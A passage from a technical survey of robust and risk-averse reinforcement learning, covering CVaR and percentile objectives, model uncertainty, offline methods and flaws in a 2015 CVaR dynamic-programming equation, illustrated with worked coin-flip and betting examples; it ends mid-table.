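Harrison, Garg and colleagues (2017), in *ADAPT*, compared disturbances included in training with disturbances left out of it. Their method runs a policy in the simulator and records the path. In the target environment, a second controller repeatedly plans a short distance ahead to keep the system close to that path. In one test, they ran a simulated car's policy, trained with five randomised parameters, both with and without the second controller.

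When the test varied the same kinds of parameters as training had, the policy alone did slightly better on average, though its results varied more. When the test added hills or a constant bias in the controls, the second controller helped a great deal. Randomised training had therefore protected the car mainly against the kinds of error included in that training. The hopper, by contrast, tolerated unfamiliar masses, possibly because a change in mass resembles the changes in friction and inertia in its training, whereas a hill adds a force that was absent from the car's training. Harrison and colleagues used EPOpt with ε = 1, so their test does not show whether selecting the worst trajectories would have helped with the hills.

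No choice of ε helps when all the simulators share the same error. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example with a limit on how much harm, such as damage, the agent may cause. One action earns the most reward and stays within the limit in every simulator, but exceeds it in reality. Training on any mixture of the simulators selects that action, however close they are to the real environment. Giving all the weight to the worst simulator would still select it, because the action stays within the limit there too.

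In *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, Kim and Sreenath (2026) tested EPOpt outside its training range. A simulated quadrotor had to move a weight on a cable along a set path. In training the weight was at most 0.25 kilograms and the cable at most half a metre long. The test doubled both limits and the range of the random forces on the quadrotor.

| Training method | Tracking error within the training range (cm) | Tracking error outside it (cm) | Crashes outside it |
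|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (PPO) | 7.5 | 18.2 | 40% |
| Randomised physics | 7.8 | 14.6 | 12% |
| EPOpt | 9.1 | 13.9 | 16% |
| Learned adversary (RARL) | 8.4 | 15.2 | 25% |
| Kim and Sreenath's method (RAPO) | 7.6 | 9.4 | 0% |

EPOpt was the least accurate method within the training range and did not clearly improve on plain randomisation outside it. Its tracking error there was slightly lower, but that measure excludes runs that crashed, and EPOpt crashed slightly more often (16 per cent against 12 per cent). Kim and Sreenath say the crash rates are based on 20 episodes. Twenty episodes can't produce either of these rates, so they may be averages over several training runs, but in any case the difference is too small to rank the two methods. RAPO's crash rate of zero is more impressive, although a policy that crashed 14 per cent of the time would still complete 20 episodes without a crash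 about one time in twenty.

RAPO works on two levels. It raises the probability of simulators in which the current policy does badly, using exponential weights like those of the entropic adversary. At every step, it also shifts probability towards the worst of the next states that the simulators predict. Kim and Sreenath use deterministic simulators, so these predictions differ only because the physics differs. Both levels therefore mainly address uncertainty about the model, and the second lets the physics change from one step to the next, as a rectangular ambiguity set does. On a simulated walker, removing either level made the policy less robust.

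These tests all took place in simulation. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* reports that randomising the physics was not enough for real legged robots. Engineers first had to improve the motor model and then randomise only what remained uncertain.

### Robust tree search on a gambling problem

*Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2025) tested ambiguity sets instead of CVaR. Monte Carlo tree search chooses an action by simulating many possible futures from the current state. The paper's robust version applies the robust Bellman equation to the states the search visits. In one test, a gambler starts with 5 units, can stake any whole number on each bet, and wins on reaching 10. The chance of winning each bet differs between the planner's model and the actual game.

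When the assumed chance of winning a bet was 0.5 or more, ordinary search settled on staking everything on a single bet, and it did badly when the true chance was lower. The robust versions made smaller bets and had steadier results. Dam and colleagues conclude that small bets are more robust because they preserve capital, but the exact probabilities do not support this explanation. A single bet of 5 wins the game with probability p, the chance of winning a bet, and a series of one-unit bets wins it with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)⁵).

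| True chance of winning a bet | One bet of 5 units | One-unit bets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.999 |

A planner that assumes a 0.6 chance of winning should make small bets, so the single large bet was a mistake even under its own model. If the true chance is 0.4, no strategy beats the single large bet, so small bets are the choice more vulnerable to model error. The robust planners' ambiguity sets had a radius of 0.5. Under total variation, that radius lets the adversary lower the chance from 0.6 to 0.1, and an exact robust planner would then also stake everything at once. Neither kind of search seems to have found the best policy for its own objective, so the differences between them probably depend heavily on search errors.

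A second test in the same paper supports the same conclusion. An agent crosses a frozen lake with holes in it, and some of its moves slip in a random direction. When the true chance of slipping was 0.3, ordinary search reached the goal in 10 per cent of runs when given the correct chance, but in 71 per cent when given a chance of zero. A planner that solved its model exactly would do at least as well with the correct chance as with the wrong one. The robust versions reached the goal in 12 to 35 per cent of runs with the correct model, so some of them beat ordinary search even without model error.

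### A benchmark of 273 changes

Most of these papers compare a new method with a few competitors in tests chosen by its designers. In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead tested 17 robust methods under 273 kinds and strengths of disturbance, including changes to physics, observations, actions and time delays. The robust methods did better than ordinary ones on average, but both groups did much worse as the disturbances grew. The kind of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well. Gains were larger for methods that learn by acting in an environment than for those that learn from a fixed data set.

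The benchmark's methods include domain randomisation and Queeney and Benosman's approach, which applies risk aversion across models. They do not include EPOpt or any other method that maximises the CVaR of the return.

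## 2021 to 2025: objectives that cover both chance and model error

EPOpt ranked trajectories, so it penalised bad luck and unfavourable physics together, although its stated objective covered only the physics. Other methods combine the two deliberately by giving the agent a probability distribution over models, usually inferred from data, and applying a risk measure to it. They differ mainly in what they average over before measuring the risk.

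### Percentile optimisation

Delage and Mannor (2010), in *Percentile Optimization for Markov Decision Processes with Parameter Uncertainty*, started from the observation that a policy often performs very differently from what its designer expected, because the parameters of the model usually come from data. Their percentile criterion looks for the policy with the best guarantee on its mean return:

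maximise y over policies π and numbers y, provided that E[Z under π and P] ≥ y with probability at least 1 − δ

The model P is random here, and δ is the accepted chance that the true mean return is below y. At δ = 0 the criterion is the worst case over all possible models, and at δ = 0.5 it is the median, as *Optimizing Percentile Criterion Using Robust MDPs* (2019) points out. Delage and Mannor presented the criterion as a trade-off between optimistic and pessimistic views of the model in an earlier conference paper, *Percentile Optimization in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Application to Efficient Exploration*.

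The criterion applies value at risk to the mean returns under the different models, so the spread of returns within a model doesn't affect the agent's choice. Among the three routes, the agent takes route B at every δ, because B returns 0 or 14 with equal probability and so has a mean of 7 under both models. Like a robust MDP, this criterion makes most sense for a policy that will run many times.

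Finding the best policy is NP-hard in general. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes one exception, in which the agent knows the transition probabilities and has a Gaussian belief about the rewards. Otherwise, a common approach is to build an ambiguity set that contains the true model with probability 1 − δ and solve the robust MDP. The resulting guarantee is valid but can be much too low.

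*Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a small example in which one transition leads to a reward of 0.25, 0.25 or −1. The agent's belief about the three probabilities is a Dirichlet distribution with parameters 10, 10 and 1, which act like counts of past observations. At δ = 0.2, a standard construction produces a set of models, the worst of which gives the bad outcome a probability of 0.18, so the guaranteed mean is 0.025. But under the agent's belief, the probability of the bad outcome has only about a 2 per cent chance of exceeding 0.18, and the exact percentile value is about 0.15. The set is too wide because it has to contain the whole true model, including how probability is split between the two outcomes with the same reward.

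### An unknown coin

Suppose the coin in the three-flip chain lands heads with probability either 1/4 or 3/4. The two are equally likely, and the agent flips the same coin all three times.

| Return | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 coin | 27/64 | 27/64 | 9/64 | 1/64 |
| 3/4 coin | 1/64 | 9/64 | 27/64 | 27/64 |
| One of the two, equally likely | 14/64 | 18/64 | 18/64 | 14/64 |
| Fair coin | 8/64 | 24/64 | 24/64 | 8/64 |

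The chance of heads on any single flip is 1/2, so the average model is a fair coin. But the return is more variable than with a fair coin, because heads tend to come together. The objectives give these values:

| Objective | Value |
|---|---|
| CVaR at 1/2 in the average model | 0.75 |
| CVaR at 1/2 of the true mixture | 0.5625 |
| Mean under the worse coin | 0.75 |
| CVaR at 1/2 under the worse coin | 0.156 |

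An agent that plans in the average model accounts for chance but not for uncertainty about the coin. The mean under the worse coin, which is also the percentile value for any δ below 1/2, accounts only for that uncertainty. Both values are 0.75 by coincidence. The CVaR of the mixture covers both sources of bad returns and is below 0.75. The objective in the last row is the most cautious because it takes the worse half of the outcomes under the worse coin.

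If someone draws a new coin before each flip, the flips are independent and the returns have the same distribution as for a fair coin. The CVaR of the mixture then rises to 0.75, and planning in the average model does no worse. The average model therefore fails only because the error persists from one step to the next.

The effect grows with the length of the episode. Over 100 flips, the CVaR at 1/2 is 46.0 in the average model, but only about 25 if the coin is fixed, because the worse half of episodes are almost exactly those with the 1/4 coin. The effect also grows with length when the agent is less uncertain. After the agent has seen 100 flips, half of them heads, its belief about the chance of heads has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Over the next three flips, this uncertainty alone gives the return a standard deviation of 0.15, while chance alone gives 0.87. Over the next 100 flips,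 each gives about 5.

### One budget for the prior and the transitions

Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2021), in *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the CVaR of the mixture. In their example, an automated taxi learns about the day's traffic only as it drives, while traffic lights and pedestrians remain random. The worst journeys combine heavy traffic with bad luck at the lights.

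Their agent plans in a Bayes-adaptive MDP, in which the state includes the history of the episode and therefore the agent's current belief about the model. In the unknown-coin example, a head on the first flip raises the probability that the coin is the 3/4 coin from 1/2 to 3/4, and the probability of a second head from 1/2 to 5/8. The agent can plan ahead to use what it will learn from the first flip.

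The CVaR again equals a worst-case mean with a budget of 1/α. The adversary may now change the prior probability of each model as well as the transitions within it. On every combination of a model and a history, the factor on the prior times all the factors on the transitions must not exceed 1/α. For the unknown coin at α = 1/2, the budget is 2:

| Where the adversary uses its budget | Lowest mean return |
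|---|---|
| Only on the choice of coin | 0.75 |
| Only on the flips | 0.906 |
| On both | 0.5625 |

In the last row, the adversary raises the probability of the 1/4 coin from 1/2 to 27/32, a factor of about 1.69. This leaves a factor of about 1.19 for the flips of that coin, just enough to rule out every sequence with more than one head.

The proposition has the same gap as the 2015 one, because its transition factors depend only on the current state, the action and the next state. The planner, RA-BAMCP, avoids the gap by solving a game in which the adversary sees the whole history. It searches a tree in which the agent, the adversary and chance take turns. The adversary can choose among infinitely many distortions, so the planner uses the results of those it has already tried to choose the next one.

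#### The betting game

In one test, the agent starts with 10 units of money and may bet 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10 units on each of six rounds. It doesn't know the chance of winning. Its belief is a Beta(10/11, 1/11) distribution, with a mean of 10/11, which puts most of its weight on games that the agent almost always wins and a little on games that it mostly loses. Rigter and colleagues ran each planner for 2,000 episodes and drew a new chance of winning from this distribution for every episode. The results at α = 0.03, with a planner that maximises the mean for comparison, were:

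| Planner | CVaR at 0.03 | Mean final money |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR in the average model | 0.00 | 15.72 |
| CVaR with the belief, value iteration | 10.00 | 10.00 |
| CVaR with the belief, RA-BAMCP | 9.98 | 10.00 |
| CVaR with the belief, policy gradient | 2.90 | 27.34 |
| Mean with the belief | 0.00 | 59.36 |

A strategy of chasing losses shows why the average model fails. The agent bets 1, then 2, then 5, and stops at its first win. In the average model, the chance of three losses in a row is 1 in 1,331, and the strategy has a CVaR of about 10.8, which is better than not betting. Under the true belief, a loss suggests that the game is bad, so the chance of losing the next bet rises to 55 per cent. Three losses in a row then have a probability of 3.5 per cent and make up the whole tail, so the CVaR is 2.

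The two successful planners protected their money by hardly betting, as their mean of 10.00 shows. Both value-iteration planners used the 2015 equation, which has an error when used to choose policies. One still reached 10.00, so that error alone does not explain the difference. The policy gradient result shows that a correct belief is not enough if the optimisation stops at a poor policy.

At α = 0.2, all four CVaR planners scored between 19.3 and 20.8, with standard errors of about 1, so the average model was adequate there. The difference reappeared in a second test, where a car had to learn the travel times of four kinds of road. At α = 0.2, RA-BAMCP reached a CVaR of 27.8 and the average-model planner 20.4. When the average-model planner was set to optimize CVaR at α = 0.03, its CVaR at 0.2 rose to 26.1. Extra caution about chance partly made up for ignoring uncertainty about the travel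 times. The same correction works for the unknown coin, since the CVaR at 2/7 in the average model is also 0.5625, but a designer must work out the mixture first to find the right level.

Keeping the belief takes a lot of computation because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with episode length. Value iteration with the belief took over two hours even on the betting game. RA-BAMCP took about 18 seconds per episode, but it has to recompute the belief at every node of its search tree, which rules out complicated priors.

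### RASR: entropic risk with a changing model

Hau and colleagues avoid the growing histories. Earlier "soft-robust" methods had applied a risk measure to the mean return across models, much like the percentile criterion. RASR, short for "risk-averse soft-robust", instead applies entropic risk to both chance and model uncertainty, with a new model at every step. Since the average model is then enough, the agent can plan backward with

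V_t(s) = max over actions a of { entropic risk, with aversion θγ^t, of r(s, a) + γ·V_{t+1}(s′) }

where s′ comes from the average model. The best policy is deterministic and needs only the current state and the step number.

Assuming a new model at every step removes the doubt that matters most, which is doubt about a model that is fixed but unknown. With θ = ln 3, the unknown coin is worth 0.951, but its value under the average model is 1.107. Hau and colleagues chose the changing model because it is easier to optimise and could serve as a foundation for work on fixed models. It suits a parameter that fluctuates, such as daily demand, but not a lasting error like the farmer's about the pesticide.

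Because entropic risk changes with the units of the return, Hau and colleagues also extend the method to the entropic value at risk, which for returns at level α is

EVaR_α(Z) = max over θ > 0 of { entropic risk of Z at θ + ln(α)/θ }

This measure, which Ni and Lai also used, is coherent. Level α corresponds to a limit of ln(1/α) on relative entropy. The measure lacks the tower property, so the agent can't plan backward with it directly. Instead, the algorithm solves the entropic problem for a range of values of θ and keeps the best result. The measure is never higher than CVaR at the same level. For three flips of a fair coin at α = 1/2, it is about 0.52, while CVaR is 0.75.

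Hau and colleagues also warn against assuming that such a combined objective always reduces to a robust MDP. The known equivalence requires a risk measure that permits backward planning, and CVaR of the total return, value at risk and EVaR do not permit it.

### Policies learned from fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed data set and can't try anything new during training. A policy may then drift towards actions that the data hardly cover, where a learned model can be badly wrong in the policy's favour. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, treat this danger as one more source of variable outcomes. Their method, 1R2R, trains several neural networks to predict the next state. The networks tend to agree where data are plentiful and disagree elsewhere. To simulate a step, the method:

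1. draws a batch of possible next states from the networks' combined predictions;
2. ranks them by their estimated value and keeps the worst share α;
3. continues the simulation from one of those.

This is nested CVaR in the average model, so an action becomes unattractive if its outcome is random or if the networks disagree about it. Rigter and colleagues work out the Gaussian case. Let a be the standard deviation of the next state's value due to chance, and e the standard deviation due to disagreement between networks. At α = 0.1, the CVaR is below the mean by

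1.755 · √(a² + e²)

Because the two parts combine under a square root, disagreement adds less to the penalty when chance already contributes more. Disagreement of e = 1 adds 1.755 when the environment is deterministic, but only 0.216 when chance contributes a = 4. The method therefore gives the least additional protection against model error in noisy environments.

Two tests with random outcomes show how much each kind of aversion contributed. In one, the agent converts 100 units of a currency before a deadline at a fluctuating exchange rate. In the other, it chooses doses of two HIV drugs whose effectiveness varies at random. The table gives normalised scores, with the mean in brackets:

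| Method | Averse to | Currency, CVaR at 0.1 (mean) | HIV, CVaR at 0.1 (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1R2R | chance and model error | 64.0 (78.8) | 53.9 (73.5) |
| 1R2R with one network | chance | 61.3 (80.1) | 47.3 (64.3) |
| 1R2R without risk aversion | neither | 31.4 (99.7) | 41.2 (56.7) |
| RAMBO | model error | 28.7 (99.6) | 52.5 (73.3) |
| CODAC | chance, with a separate penalty for unfamiliar actions | 67.6 (74.0) | 26.7 (59.9) |

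In the currency test, nearly all of the benefit came from aversion to chance, since one network did almost as well as several. In the HIV test, RAMBO almost matched 1R2R, even though RAMBO has no aversion to chance. Rigter describes RAMBO as a scalable way to solve a robust MDP for offline learning, using a model that is deliberately trained to be pessimistic. Only 1R2R was close to the best in both tests, which is the main argument for covering both chance and model error when a designer doesn't know which will matter.

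Performance also depended on the data. On a simulated walker with strong random forces and data from a mixture of good and mediocre policies, 1R2R had a CVaR score of 10.8, while TD3+BC, a risk-neutral method that stays close to the actions in the data, scored 60.2. Rigter and colleagues chose the risk level for each data set by trying policies in the real environment. Most of the competing methods were also tuned this way, so the comparison is reasonable, but a designer who has only the data could not do this.

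#### Model risk in the return distribution

Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, represent model error with a set of possible return distributions instead of possible transition models. Several networks, called critics, each estimate the whole return distribution. The method takes the lowest of their means and the highest of their standard deviations. The set contains every distribution with that mean and standard deviation that lies within a certain Wasserstein distance of the most pessimistic critic's estimate. This distance increases as the critics disagree more. The agent maximises the worst CVaR, or a similar risk measure, over the set.

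When the distance is large enough that it no longer constrains the set, the worst CVaR is the mean minus √((1 − α)/α) standard deviations. For three fair coin flips at α = 1/2, this is 1.5 − 0.866 = 0.634, compared with an ordinary CVaR of 0.75. Unlike the CVaR set, this set can include returns to which every critic assigns zero probability. If all the critics have the same error, the distance shrinks to zero and the agent uses ordinary CVaR.

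Yoo and Woo report that the method reduced risk by 11.2 to 18.5 per cent. In a highly leveraged currency market, the average CVaR at 1/2 was 557 over five training runs, compared with 454 for the same system without the worst case. The standard deviation across runs of the new method was 173, so this comparison alone is weak evidence. But Yoo and Woo also tested the system with and without two other components, and adding the worst case raised the CVaR by 37 to 170 points in all four combinations. The gap was clearer with Wang's risk measure, at 1,640 against 1,308, with standard deviations of 58 and 90. In a calmer stock market, the CVaR hardly changed (31.2 against 30.9), which fits the idea that the method helps most when estimates are unreliable.

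The method also lowered the collision rate of a simulated drone in wind from 14.8 to 11.6 per cent, but this difference is smaller than the variation between training runs. On standard robot data sets, its average score was 68.6, compared with 67.4 or 67.8 for 1R2R, depending on the risk measure 1R2R used. Because these robots move deterministically and the scores are means, the results show only that both methods can handle gaps in the data.

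### Separate measures for chance and for models

Han and colleagues use an "inner" risk measure for chance within a model and an "outer" one for doubt between models, as in their example of the policymaker and the poorest 5 per cent. For the unknown coin, the combinations are:

| | Mean over coins | CVaR at 1/2 over coins |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over flips | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| CVaR at 1/2 over flips | 0.906 | 0.156 |

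In the bottom right cell, the adversary has a budget of 2 for the coin and a separate budget of 2 for the flips. Pooling them into a single budget of 4 gives the mixture's CVaR at level 1/4, which is 0.125, slightly lower than the value in the cell. Two moderate levels therefore make an agent nearly as cautious as one severe level.

The table shows the results of applying each measure once. Han and colleagues apply both measures at every step to obtain a Bellman equation. This reduces the bottom right value to 0, because on each flip the outer measure selects the 1/4 coin and the inner measure selects tails. Like a rectangular ambiguity set, this calculation does not account for all the flips using the same coin.

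The agent acts for a while, updates its belief by Bayes' rule and plans again. Han and colleagues proved that the agent comes close to the best risk-averse policy for its training environment. The main term in their bound on the data needed is proportional to 1/(α₁α₂)², where α₁ and α₂ are the inner and outer CVaR levels, so halving both levels multiplies that term by 16.

In one of their experiments, the agent sees the number of heads in ten coin tosses and may bet on whether the next ten will produce more or fewer. In training, the chance of heads was 0.6. A risk-neutral agent declined to bet only after six heads, while an agent with an inner CVaR at 1/2 declined after five, six or seven. Han and colleagues then tested the policies on other coins, with chances of heads from 0.3 to 0.9. An outer CVaR gave a lower worst-case cost than an outer mean.

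This protection fades as data accumulate, because the belief narrows to the true training coin and both outer measures then lead to the same policy. The test coins still differ from the training coin as much as before, so the agent becomes certain about the wrong environment. Han and colleagues suggest that stopping the training early may help. Data from one environment do not show how much another may differ, and an outer measure based on those data can't supply that information.

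A second experiment, on warehouse management, compares risk aversion with robustness more directly. The risk-neutral agent restocked to 8 units whenever 2 or fewer remained. An agent with an inner CVaR at 1/2 also restocked to 8, but did so when 4 or fewer remained. A robust agent with a limit on relative entropy restocked at 4 or fewer too, but only to 7. Nested CVaR is itself a worst case over models, so the different order sizes come from the shapes of the two ambiguity sets. Han and colleagues, however, see the results as illustrating the difference between risk aversion and robustness.

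The paper's last test uses historical prices. The agent has sold a one-year option on a Chinese stock index and adjusts its holdings every month to offset the risk. Both versions of the agent use the mean as the inner measure:

| Method | Loss on CSI 300 option (yuan) | Loss on SSE 50 option (yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Outer mean | 95.62 | 98.95 |
| Outer CVaR | 401.23 | 189.86 |
| Standard hedging formula (Black–Scholes) | 454.86 | 253.25 |

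Aversion to model error increased the loss both times. Caution may well cost money in an ordinary year and help in a bad one, but two price histories from the same twelve months aren't enough to test this.

### One risk level or two

One reason to use a single risk level for both chance and model error is that a missed flight is equally bad for a taxi passenger whether the cause was a wrong traffic model or a run of red lights. Another is that it avoids having to classify each uncertainty, which can be arbitrary. If someone draws a new coin before every flip, a designer may treat the draw as part of the environment's randomness or as a change of model. The distribution of returns and its CVaR are the same either way. With separate measures, the value can depend on the classification. An agent that uses the mean for chance and CVaR at 1/2 for models, applied at every flip, values the three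 flips at 1.5 if the draw counts as randomness and 0.75 if it counts as a change of model.

A single CVaR level can't express some reasonable preferences. In the three-route example, if the model in which route C returns nothing has a probability of 5 per cent, a designer might prefer route B, a gamble with known odds, to the certain 5 of route A, but prefer A to route C, whose return depends on which model is right. With one CVaR level for both chance and model error, preferring B to A requires α above 7/9, and preferring A to C requires α below 0.3. An agent that uses the mean for chance and the worst 5 per cent for models has both preferences, since it values B at 7 and C at 0.

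The single level also relies on the agent estimating the two uncertainties in proportion. If the networks in an ensemble disagree too little, 1R2R will give too little weight to model error, and lowering α to compensate also makes the agent more averse to ordinary chance. Rigter and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest separate levels when the estimates are poorly calibrated.

None of the experiments described here compares a single risk level with separate levels for chance and model error on the same task. A single level seems the better default when each episode matters by itself and the belief over models is trustworthy, because CVaR then directly measures the average of the worst outcomes the agent expects to face. Separate levels are more useful when a designer accepts the risk from known odds but distrusts the belief over models. However, they require choosing a second level, and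 the hedging test shows that a cautious choice can substantially reduce performance.

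## 2023 to 2026: limits on planning with either objective

Most methods for finding a policy that scores well on an objective rely on dynamic programming, which needs a Bellman equation for that objective. Work published since 2023 shows that few objectives have one. The equation that Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015 for the CVaR of the total return can lead to the wrong policy. When the agent is averse to uncertainty about its model, almost no risk measure except the worst case has a Bellman equation on the original states.

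### A counterexample with one decision

In 2023, Hau and colleagues published an example in which the 2015 equation fails even though the agent makes only one decision. The episode starts in one of two states with equal probability, and α = 1/2. In the first state, the agent can take a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, or take 0 for certain. The second state always yields 10.

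Randomising between the two actions cannot raise the CVaR above that of the better action, so there are only two policies to check:

- If the agent gambles, its return is −50 with probability 0.2, 10 with probability 0.5 and 100 with probability 0.3. The worst half of outcomes contains all of the −50s and three fifths of the 10s, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14.
- If the agent takes the certain 0, the worst half of outcomes is all zeros, and the CVaR is 0.

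The best attainable CVaR is therefore 0, but the 2015 equation reports 4.

The 4 comes from the order in which the agent and the adversary move. Let q be the probability that the adversary gives to the first state. The nominal probability is 1/2 and the budget is 2, so q can be anything from 0 to 1. With these numbers, the risk level y that the agent carries into the first state equals q, and the worst-case mean there is the average of the worst share q of outcomes. The overall mean is q times that average plus (1 − q) times 10:

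| Adversary's q | Agent gambles | Agent takes 0 | Better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

In the real problem, the agent picks an action and the adversary then picks the q that is worst for that action. The lowest value is −14 for the gamble and 0 for the certain payoff, so the agent takes the certain payoff. The 2015 equation lets the agent's action depend on y, which reveals q. The agent can then gamble when q is high and take the certain payoff when q is low, so the adversary minimises the last column, where the lowest value is 4.

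In symbols, the equation replaces

max over policies of { min over q of the mean }

with

min over q of { max over policies of the mean }

The second expression is never lower than the first, because moving last is never a disadvantage. Chow and colleagues' argument holds only if the two are equal, which in general they are not. Solving the equation at more risk levels does not help, since 4 is its exact solution.

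At q = 0.6 the two actions tie, so in this example a lucky planner would still take the certain 0. Hau and colleagues give another example in which luck does not help. Its two states are again equally likely, and the agent has three actions in the first. With a payoff of 200 in the second state, the following payoffs reproduce their results:

| Action in the first state | Payoff there | CVaR at 0.25 | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.75 |
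|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −600 (probability 1/4) or 600 (3/4) | −200 | 0 | 133 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| 3 | −100 or 300, equally likely | −100 | 50 | 100 |

At α = 0.5 the best action is 3, with a CVaR of 50. The 2015 equation gives a value of 100 and selects action 1 or 2, each of which has a CVaR of 0. It does not select action 3 at any α. Hau and colleagues show that such losses can occur at every α strictly between 0 and 1 and can be arbitrarily large.

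### What survives

The equivalence between static CVaR and a budgeted adversary still holds, because the policy is fixed before the adversary moves. A policy that maximises CVaR is therefore still the best policy against that adversary. The 2015 equation also gives the right CVaR for a fixed policy, as long as the policy's actions do not depend on the adversary's hypothetical choices. Hau and colleagues suspect that this is why the error went unnoticed for so long. The crash counts in the 2015 grid experiment remain valid too, since they describe what the computed policy did, whether or not it was the best one.

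Hau and colleagues' result refutes only the claims of optimality. Besides the 2015 algorithm, they list several later methods that are affected because they built on it, including the Bayes-adaptive planner by Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes and a motion planner for automated vehicles.

The equation's output is still useful as an upper bound on the best attainable CVaR, apart from rounding between risk levels. A designer can run the recommended policy in a simulator to measure its real CVaR, and the best attainable value then lies between the two numbers. In the version of the three-flip chain where the agent may take 0.4 points instead of the third flip, the equation reports 0.95 at α = 1/2 and the recommended policy achieves it, so the policy must be optimal. In the example with three actions, the two numbers are 0 and 100, so the designer can see that something may be wrong.

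Value at risk does not have this problem. Hau and colleagues prove that an agent can maximise it by dynamic programming with the risk level as an extra state variable, much as Chow and colleagues tried to do for CVaR. This works because the formula for value at risk takes a maximum over the risk levels passed on to the next states, where the formula for CVaR takes a minimum. The agent also maximises, and two maximisations can be done in either order.

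The entropic value at risk does worse than CVaR. Ni and Lai proposed an equation for it in 2022, modelled on the one for CVaR, but Hau and colleagues show that this equation is wrong even when there is nothing to decide. In their example, the return is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and α = 0.75. The entropic value at risk allows the adversary a relative entropy of ln(1/0.75) ≈ 0.288, enough to lower the probability of a 1 to about 0.14. The proposed equation also caps each density ratio at 1/α, as CVaR does, which keeps that probability from falling below 1/3. It therefore gives a value of 0.33 instead of 0.14. Hau and colleagues derive a correct equation for fixed policies, in which the adversary divides its total relative entropy among the branches, but using it to choose a policy leads to the same problem of order.

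### Tracking the reward so far

A method from 2011, by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, does find the best policy for static CVaR. It adds the accumulated reward to the state instead of a risk level. The method starts from Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula, in which CVaR is a maximum over a threshold w. Since the agent is also maximising, the order does not matter:

best CVaR_α = max over w of { w − (1/α) · min over policies of E[(w − Z)⁺] }

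For a given w, the inner problem is to minimise the average shortfall below a target. This is an ordinary MDP once the state includes x, the part of the target that the agent has not yet earned. Without discounting, the recursion is

U_t(s, x) = min over actions a of { Σ P(s, a, s′) · U_{t+1}(s′, x − r) }

At the end of the episode, U is x if x is positive and zero otherwise. With discounting, the agent divides the remaining target by γ after each step and multiplies the later shortfall by γ. The planner solves the recursion for a range of targets and then picks the best w.

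In the three-flip chain with the optional 0.4 points, the best target at α = 1/2 is w = 1.4. Before the last choice, the agent compares these average shortfalls:

| First two flips | Still to earn | Shortfall if it flips | Shortfall if it takes 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No heads | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| One head | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Two heads | nothing | 0 | 0 |

The agent flips after two tails and takes the 0.4 after one head. Its average shortfall is 0.9/4 = 0.225, and the CVaR is 1.4 − 0.225/0.5 = 0.95. The method also gives the right answers in both of Hau and colleagues' examples. In the example with three actions, the best target at α = 0.5 is 200. With that target, the actions' shortfalls in the first state are 200, 200 and 150, so the agent picks action 3, and the CVaR is 200 − 150 = 50.

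The drawback is the size of the enlarged state. Over 100 coin flips there are only 101 possible totals, but if the rewards are arbitrary numbers, every sequence of events can have its own total, and the planner has to round the totals. The accumulated reward also has no fixed range, whereas a risk level lies between 0 and 1. Researchers therefore considered the older method impractical and turned to risk levels.

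### Reweighting steps and reweighting episodes

The counterexamples show that the 2015 equation fails, but not which policies it values incorrectly. Godbout and Durand address this by studying evaluation instead of optimisation. They consider policies whose action depends on the current state and the risk level y. For such a policy, they define the CVaR evaluation gap as the value that the recursion assigns to the policy minus the true CVaR of its returns. They prove that this gap is never negative, so the recursion can overestimate the policy's CVaR but can't underestimate it.

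In the three-action example, the 2015 algorithm's rule for the first state is to take action 1 if the level y is above 0.5 and action 2 otherwise. An agent that starts at α = 0.5 follows the recursion's worst case, which leaves both states at their nominal probability. Its level is therefore still 0.5 at the first state, and it takes action 2. The agent's return is 0 or 200 with equal probability, so its CVaR at 0.5 is 0.

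An adversary has to double the probability of the first state to bring the mean down to 0. In the recursion, doubling that probability also raises y from 0.5 to 1, where the rule takes action 1, which has a mean of 300. Any increase in the probability changes the agent's action in the first state, so the recursion's adversary does best to leave the probabilities alone, which gives a mean of 100. The real agent would never switch to action 1, because the level it calculates on reaching the first state is always 0.5.

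Godbout and Durand turn this into an exact condition. The recursion gives the true CVaR of a policy if and only if a worst-case reweighting of whole episodes can be broken into steps, with a risk level for every partial history, such that:

- the level starts at α and ends at α times the factor on the whole episode;
- at each step, the factors on the possible next states average 1 under the nominal model;
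- at each level, the policy's rule picks the action that the agent actually takes.

In the example, the first two requirements set the level in the first state to 1, but the last caps it at 0.5. The last requirement holds automatically for a policy that ignores y, so the recursion evaluates such policies correctly. These results cover deterministic policies and a finite number of steps.

### One policy for every risk level

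Godbout and Durand use the same three actions to prove that solving the 2015 equation once cannot, in general, give the best policy for every α, whatever algorithm computes the policy. Part of the equation's appeal was that it seemed to allow this. A user who wanted more caution would only have had to start from a lower level.

The best action in the first state is 2 at α = 0.25, 3 at α = 0.5 and 1 at α = 0.75. The level that the agent should carry into the first state is α times the worst-case factor on that state. Equivalently, it is the share of that state's outcomes that fall in the overall tail:

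| Starting α | Best action | Share of the first state's outcomes in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | half of the 0s |
| 0.5 | 3 | the half that pay −100 |
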